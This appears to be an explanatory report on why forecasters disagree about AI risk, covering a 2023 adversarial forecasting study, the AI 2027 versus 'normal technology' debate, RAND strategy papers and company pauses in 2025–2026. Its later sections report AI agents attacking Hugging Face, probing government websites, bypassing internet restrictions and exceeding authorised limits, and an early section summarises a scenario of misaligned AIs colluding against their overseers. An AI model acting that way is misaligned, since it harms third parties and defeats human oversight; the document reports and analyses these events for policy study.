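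They disagreed far more about what would follow. Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics explained why they expected such a long delay. Some thought many important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Sceptics also suggested that robots might improve much more slowly than software, that AI might run out of useful training data, and that companies or governments might decide not to use the most powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this last outcome a 20% chance by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave it 4%. Most of these reasons resemble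 Narayanan's case for slow change.

The groups' forecasts didn't overlap on whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned participants gave probabilities from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%, while the sceptics gave probabilities from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%. This supports Cotra's impression that people who expect AI to speed up the economy are more worried about AI.

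If explosive growth happened, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.5% and the median concerned participant at 26%, so expected speed doesn't necessarily explain the worry. Ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four neither. Some thought explosive growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show how dangerous AI could become.

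So in this study, most of the gap would remain if one side adopted the other's growth forecast. But growth is a measure of impact takeoff, and participants who imagined a year of explosive growth were also imagining that humanity had survived it. Participants were not asked how likely catastrophe would be if superintelligence followed AGI within a year, which would be a better test of the argument between MIRI and its critics.

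### A thousand years instead of eighty

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
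| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The last row implies a total risk of about 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups agree much more about the long run.

However, both the period and the list of outcomes changed. At the end of the study, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes over the same period, it was less than five times the sceptics' estimate. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduced the ratio to 1.3. Measured as a ratio, most of the new agreement therefore comes from including less extreme outcomes. In percentage points, however, the wider list increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the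 longer period then reduces it to 10.

Much of the sceptics' doubt was about whether AI would kill everyone. The median sceptic gave a 0.02% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 12%. But the two groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill most people, not just about whether a few would survive somewhere remote. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

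### The reasons people gave

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement about AI:

- How long it will take before AI is far more capable than people in every relevant field. This combines timelines with takeoff speed, and since both groups expect powerful AI this century, more of it is probably about takeoff speed.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, which is a question of alignment difficulty.
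- Whether it would remain hard for a very advanced AI to kill everyone.
- How well society would respond to the danger.

The last two don't fit neatly under timelines, takeoff or alignment, though a faster takeoff would give society less time to respond. (This sorting is again the present author's.)

These disagreements stem from one about how to reason. Sceptics tended to list the steps that would have to happen before humanity could die out, and to multiply their probabilities. A concerned participant called Teshi described the opposite habit of listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. As an invented example, if extinction needs four steps, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.16%. If survival needs two steps, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 19%. These results are close to the two groups' final medians, even though neither calculation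 uses an extreme probability. The argument that the sceptics left out of their summary leads to the second calculation.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this disagreement as a difference in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often wiped out others when it arrived, as humans did with many large mammals.

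Readers of the institute's summary questioned how general the difference is. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different, so the concerned group's reliance on theory might come from the position it was defending. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough. Researchers would need to watch the two groups argue about something other than AI to find out whether they reason differently in general.

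### Limits of the study

The sample of 22 was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the ranking of many cruxes could be due to chance. They also chose participants for their strong disagreement. The study can't show why MacAskill, at 1–10%, is less worried than Shulman, or why MIRI's leaders are above 90% when Shlegeris is at about 35%. Several of the takeoff-speed arguments in earlier sections were between people who would all have been in the study's concerned group, and nobody in that group gave an initial estimate above 65%.

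Most of the questions had to be answerable by 2030, which excluded many disagreements about later events. The sceptics' scores were also bound to be small in absolute terms. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later.

People may also be poor at predicting how they would change their minds. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if two incidents occurred in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median estimate among concerned participants was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Concerned participants also often expected specific new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because of political attention to AI.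 One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

The scores measure how much beliefs change, but not whether actions would change too. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. For someone who thinks this, the disagreement between the two groups doesn't affect policy. Another sceptic also called a 1% risk high, but the study didn't ask participants which policies they would support at different levels of risk, so it can't show how many would agree with the first sceptic.

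### How the forecasts have turned out

The accuracy of superforecasters and experts so far gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from 2022 that had an answer by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. The tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so this result doesn't reflect accuracy on AI alone.

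Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one question. In the tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but one result can't show that they are better at predicting extinction. Learning that AI had improved faster than expected also would not have changed most of the 2023 participants' forecasts much.

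The sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was such a demonstration. It doesn't by itself settle the study's question about METR, which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a test. Researchers could now ask the same people for new estimates and compare the actual changes with the changes those people had predicted.

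The expert median of 2050 for AGI, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate panel whose answers the institute published in June 2026. AGI there means AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date assumes that AGI does arrive by 2100, and the median superforecaster's date under the same assumption was 2047. Someone who holds both expert medians therefore gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

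The superforecasters' date is only three years earlier than the experts'. In 2022, superforecasters were much less worried about extinction than experts. If they still are, later timelines can't explain the difference. But the two studies questioned different people, and the experts on a general panel may be less worried than the safety researchers who took part in 2023.

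## What people with opposed forecasts agree on in writing

The 2023 adversarial collaboration measured how far apart participants' risk estimates were, but it didn't cover which policies they supported. Two other groups published opposed forecasts within two weeks of each other in April 2025, argued for several months, and in November published a joint article on what they agreed about, including policies.

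### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, starting a feedback loop that soon makes AI far more capable than people. In its worst branch, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to defend them against each other, but the AIs make a deal between themselves. The group later wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to critics, that it expected this loop to begin in 2 to 10 years.

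Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect profound changes, but over decades, because developers have to turn new methods into useful products and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimated that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

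Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff. They expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to involve supervising AI. This is close to the no-takeoff picture that Cotra attributes to most people who doubt the danger, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider themselves AI sceptics.

### Where their recommendations conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage when something unexpected happens. They think many such measures would help however AI develops. Examples are transparency requirements, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and whistleblower protections. Other measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. The main example is promoting competition, partly by releasing open models that anyone can download and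 modify. They would pursue these measures too, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

*AI as Normal Technology* rejects *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or bans on open models. It accepts that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of developers. But the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Even if enforcement succeeded, many products would rely on the same few models and share their flaws, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access they need for safety work, and governments might neglect the defences they would need if a model leaked.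 The paper argues that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think a compromise between the opposing views is unlikely to work. Transparency needs no compromise, while open models and nonproliferation each reduce one danger but increase another. They also object to choosing policies by expected value, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate the risk, and people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

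Some invented numbers show why certain measures divide the two sides and others don't.

| Measure | Value if AI is normal | Value if superintelligence comes soon | Worth doing if the chance of superintelligence soon is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | +1 | +5 | Anything |
| Limiting who can build powerful AI | −5 | +45 | Above 10% |
| Promoting open models | +5 | −45 | Below 10% |

People who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 50% should both support audits but disagree about the other two measures. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer robust measures, which is also a reason to support only the audits. To recommend open models as well, they have to assume that superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, which is a judgement about probability even if they give no figure.

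Both sides would also dispute the payoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation mostly makes even catastrophic risks worse in the long run, so they might replace the 45 in the second row with a negative number. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't recommend banning open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. It thinks real nonproliferation efforts mostly involve rules for companies or treaties between countries, such as an agreement by the United States and China to slow down. In its view, these would reduce both concentration of power and the risk of misalignment, so the −5 might be positive. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about what the measures would do.

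### The argument before the joint article

The two sides even disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to detect sepsis. Individual doctors don't wait for their hospitals, and one study found that 76% used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The adopters that matter most in the group's forecast are governments, armed forces and AI companies, which face little regulation and use their own latest models immediately.

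In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that having access to AI isn't the same as relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures could both be accurate, since they come from different surveys and measure different things. But neither has much bearing on how quickly an AI company could use AI to improve AI, which *AI 2027* depends on.

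The AI Futures Project calls this self-improvement its key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat it as a crux, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. In their view, regulation, a shortage of real-world data and the slow pace of experiments on people would remain however much an AI improved its own design. Yet they write that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. It is therefore at least a weak crux for them, because seeing it happen should make them less confident.

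They disagree about alignment too. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, through methods such as auditing and monitoring, and that this isn't particularly hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because it gives people more time. It compares later systems to a hostile intelligence service, which good passwords would not stop. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still worry about whether their employees are loyal.

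Narayanan and Kapoor say it is surprisingly hard to find a middle ground. They see each side's position as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence reinforce one another, so mixing the two risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The *AI 2027* forecasters, for example, keep asking them what 2035 or 2045 will look like and consider the lack of an answer a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only within the other worldview.

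But they also say that their case for slow economic change is largely separate from their case that people can control AI, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. It therefore seems consistent to hold a middle position, expecting AI to spread slowly but very capable systems to be hard to control.

Evidence can also bear on particular claims within a worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point, because by human ability they mean what people can do with tools, including AI. Even so, a contest between AI and trained teams with simple tools would test their prediction.

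### What the joint article forecasts

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk, came out of a two-day workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted in July 2025. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft of what they agreed on, and he, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors (Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen) revised it until it represented their views.

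They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the five forecasts they share.

| What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology. People mostly use it as a tool, and automating part of AI research speeds up the whole only moderately | The *AI 2027* authors think AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
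| If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the effects won't be normal | The *AI 2027* authors think superintelligence within a decade is more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from real-world use, which limits the pace |
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may outscore the best people on all the main capability benchmarks of 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor think the scores reveal little about real work, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
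| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unreliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight. Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. In early 2029 people will probably still do most jobs, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently | The *AI 2027* authors expect such faults to disappear within about 10 years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | The *AI 2027* authors expect something more important than any earlier technology to follow very soon afterwards |

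In the second row, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view will have failed or will no longer be useful. Much of the dispute about consequences is therefore about whether strong AGI can come that soon. That depends on how quickly AI can learn from the real world, because strong AGI has to be as reliable and adaptable as the best people. As in Cotra's account, the disagreement about timelines comes from a disagreement about the pace of change.

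People with very different forecasts also agree that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team accepts this "only barely", because by the time of the joint article their medians ranged from 2030 to 2035. Someone who gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and someone who gives it 1% can both agree, but only the first has much reason to prepare for it.

### Which policies they share

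On policy, the six writers agree on the following:

- Alignment is unsolved. Society should invest in alignment research, treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and develop controls that work even if alignment fails.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers should have more legal protection.
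- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people benefit from it and learn about its strengths and weaknesses.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

They give different reasons for some of these. The *AI 2027* team thinks alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because other controls will fail as AI becomes more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI's effects. The team also thinks it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI in the future, if developers can rigorously show that it is aligned or adequately controlled.

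Most of these measures require little sacrifice from either side. In April, Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed transparency, government expertise and whistleblower protections as helpful whatever happened, and hoped that people with very different beliefs could support them. The AI Futures Project had also supported transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and described its opponents as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The joint article confirms that people can support these policies without choosing between the two forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that either side would give up anything it cares about.

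The joint article doesn't cover chip export controls, licences for developers, open models or treaties to slow AI down, which are closer to the centre of the dispute. It recommends that governments watch for a secret intelligence explosion, but doesn't set out what they should do if they find one. The 25% on which the two sides are opponents could matter more than the other 75% if AI begins to improve itself quickly. But an omission doesn't always mean disagreement. Both sides separately support international cooperation, which isn't one of the joint recommendations.

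The measures may also be easy for the writers to endorse but hard for governments to carry out. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that even relatively easy policies will be a huge challenge in practice. If governments can't manage those, they say, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. They think common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs.

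Some of the shared policies could also help show which forecasts are right. If companies had to report how quickly their systems were improving and how much of their research was done by AI, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing a self-improvement loop. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their system for testing AI agents into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. This information is valuable because knowing the answer would change what the two sides do.

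The six writers chose to take part, and other people with these forecasts may be less willing to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already held 8 to 10 moderated conversations with people on the other side within a year. MIRI, which wants to halt AI development, wasn't involved. A joint text also contains only what every writer could accept. But the workshop was designed to find disagreement, so the fact that it found little about the next few years is more convincing than a list by people who had set out to agree.

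Agreement on a policy can also be fragile if people support it for incompatible reasons. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right because AI is so abnormal that the West must keep control of it and not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome the support, but the two sides could soon be opponents again if keeping control meant restricting who could build powerful AI.

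### RAND's search for shared goals

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, tried to find common ground in what people want AI to leave intact. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough international stability to build that way of living. They hope this will turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

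Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation at Fudan University, describes a debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat to humanity. In Yuan's account, both sides overlook what humanity must keep in reserve, which according to the RAND paper is the ability to direct its own future. The United States and China share an interest in keeping this ability because neither wants to lose its capacity for self-determination.

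Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the paper's co-authors, describes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) how people might lose agency, which he defines as the capacity that lets them set and pursue everything else they value. Without any dramatic moment, they might keep letting AI help with decisions because it feels convenient, until AI has shaped all the options they choose from. This could happen in a slow takeoff or without superintelligence, so people with either forecast have a reason to care about it. But agency is such a broad goal that a campaigner for a moratorium and a supporter of open models could both claim to be protecting it. Agreeing on the goal therefore commits them to even less than the joint article does.

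RAND also blames some of the confusion on definitions, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* aims to get past definitional disagreements and consider real-world implications. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes earlier crisis exercises that suggest this may be difficult. Participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

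Other RAND work looks for strategies that suit several forecasts. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends that policymakers make resilience their central goal because experts disagree so much about the speed and risks of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice, but they acknowledge that some resilience measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that adopted the whole programme would therefore be partly siding with them.

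In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen, another co-author of the common-ground paper, considers seven strategies, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He argues that each rests on unresolved assumptions, and that committing to one too early or too late closes off other options. He wants the United States to stay flexible while securing its geopolitical advantage. But deciding when it is too late to commit requires a forecast. China might also see a growing American advantage as a threat to the self-determination that both countries supposedly have an interest in protecting.

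## What organisations did as forecasts and evidence changed

Chessen's advice to stay flexible does not cover what should make an organisation commit to a plan. Since 2025 several organisations have changed their plans and explained why, so readers can see whether their stated reasons concern the date of AGI, the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment or something else. The cases are few, and an organisation's published reasons may not be its real ones. The most informative cases are those in which little changed except a forecast.

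### Two organisations with shorter timelines

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI. The main reason it gave in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) was that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, and that people had done fairly little work to reduce the risks.

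80,000 Hours had ranked AI first on its list of pressing problems since 2016, so shorter timelines changed how much effort it gave AI rather than the ranking. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and to do less to build the wider effective altruism community. This is close to the kind of decision Shulman had in mind, in which a higher probability of early AGI justifies spending more on the same thing. 80,000 Hours still went ahead with one slow project, a book version of its career guide, because the text was nearly ready and the book had a publisher.

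The shift comes close to passing Brundage's test for whether timeline research matters, because 80,000 Hours changed its plans and cited newer evidence about timelines. But many of its staff already thought AI should be the top priority, and its advisers were already favouring people who wanted to work on AI risk, so it might have made the shift anyway. Brundage also asked for cases where the change was sensible, and 80,000 Hours calls the shift a bet that might not succeed.

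The AI Futures Project changed its forecast substantially in April 2026 but didn't change its advice at the same time. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was new data from METR. Both had estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and they now estimate 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). The post explains the new dates but doesn't recommend anything.

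In July the AI Futures Project published a major recommendation, *AI 2040*, which describes how the United States and China could delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But the group had been working on this plan for a year, so it started well before the April revision. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post on the group's blog, had told readers to expect a much more comprehensive set of proposals. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo explained that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises, a reason that would also have applied under his old median of late 2029.

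### When a difference in timelines did matter

A month later, timelines did contribute to a disagreement within the group. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), AI Futures Project's members agreed that the US government should slow AI development aggressively once an Automated Coder is about to arrive, and should try out milder measures straight away. They disagreed about whether to start the aggressive measures immediately. Some thought this would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. They attributed the disagreement partly to their different median forecasts for the Automated Coder, which ranged from 2027 to 2030.

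This is better evidence than the April revision that timelines can affect decisions, because these people agree about most other things and were considering the same proposal at the same time. However, nobody in the group thought starting early would do much harm, so by their own estimates a mistake about the date would have minor consequences.

The group also gives an example of how a regulation could depend on both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. In the example, getting from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. If regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake, the government might allow each of three leading companies to create a takeover risk of roughly 1% a month. At exactly 1%, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months.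 If takeoff under the regulation lasted three years, the limit would have to be about 0.5% a month per company.

Another of its proposals depends much less on agreeing about takeoff speed in advance. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would hinder companies little if AI is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as useful as a new one. It would slow AI progress much more if AI is rapidly improving itself. The group thinks people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid might therefore accept the rule.

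### The employees' letter

Takeoff speed was the main concern of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed by the end of July 2026 (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

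People can therefore sign without being confident that takeoff will be fast, if they think it likely enough to prepare for. The letter doesn't show why each person signed, and their own statements differed. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Xerxes of Google DeepMind was concerned about alignment, because researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

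The timing makes their reasons harder to separate, because OpenAI had announced only a week earlier that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that as details emerged, people became more alarmed about the difficulty of alignment, the capabilities of current AI and companies' supervision of it. Because the attack changed several beliefs at once, we can't tell from support after July 2026 for slowing down which of those beliefs mattered most.

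The employees wrote to the government instead of simply asking their employers to slow down because of competition. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped word it. By one count based on LinkedIn figures, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first day, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Not signing doesn't necessarily mean disagreeing, so these figures can't show what most employees think.

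Soares, of MIRI, thought the letter understated the danger. He described experts as disagreeing about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and said that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. On this view, the disagreement doesn't affect what to do. The comparison is less persuasive for people who think that a long delay would also lead to many deaths, or would let a more dangerous developer take the lead. They might accept a 2% risk from AI even though nobody would accept it for a bridge.

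### Amodei's extra year or two

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter and called for companies to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is takeoff speed. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second is alignment. He thinks agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage, and he worries that this could be possible within 6 to 12 months.

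His two reasons reinforce each other, since a fast takeoff leaves less time to solve alignment. He doesn't say whether either alone would have been enough.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he now thinks extra time would be useful. Altman and Bostrom gave a similar reason for preferring that extra time come when AI is close to superintelligence. This part of Amodei's change of mind depends on what AI can already do, so it did not require a new forecast of AGI.

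Anthropic took only one step alone in September, promising outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Amodei's other proposals need cooperation between companies or governments. Altman agreed the industry should slow down and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### OpenAI's pauses

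OpenAI had already paused some work by then. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out its unreleased model Astra reaching a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for its latest models. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

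In late September, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

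These reasons are about alignment and containment, and none of them depends on when AGI will arrive. A company that expected AGI in 2060 would have the same reason to hold back a model that exceeds its authority. The August warning involved a forecast, but only of what one model would be able to do once finished.

It is hard to match each decision to one cause, even when the events are this recent. The Associated Press links the September pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* instead links it to an incident during training on 20 September. Both may have contributed.

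OpenAI's pauses also show that a company can hold back for a few weeks without an agreement between competitors. The employees' claim about competition could still be right, because a short pause after a serious incident may be in the company's own interest. Before the attack on Hugging Face, Mowshowitz had already argued that AI companies would benefit individually from moving more resources into alignment and safety. Slowing down for a year or two would hurt a company much more than a short pause.

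### Anthropic's promise to pause and its later delay

Anthropic, by contrast, had relaxed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, in February 2026. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

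The new condition is about competition, so the policy depends on takeoff dynamics. Under this rule, a company with a year's lead should pause and one with a month's lead should carry on, even if the two agree completely about AGI and alignment.

Anthropic slowed down anyway in November, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. The announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that no incident caused the delay and calls it a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety. It also calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was therefore willing to give up part of its lead, but because it no longer promised to, competitors and governments can't rely on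 it to do so again.

The dates fit more than one explanation of Anthropic's motives. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions people who dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of the company's public share sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A reputation for caution might have attracted investors in September. But Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after going public, when it no longer needed to sell those shares and the news might have worried the people who had bought them.

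### How much time alignment needs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay and explained why he opposes a complete halt. He argues that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. On the last point, he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By his account, then, Anthropic's most important decision, whether to keep building AI, depends on alignment difficulty.

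In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to think the risk is manageable, because otherwise he couldn't justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front while encouraging other companies to be safer. If so, Amodei's belief might depend on the strategy, and evidence that alignment is hard might not change it. Outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop, which its 2023 plan also left open.

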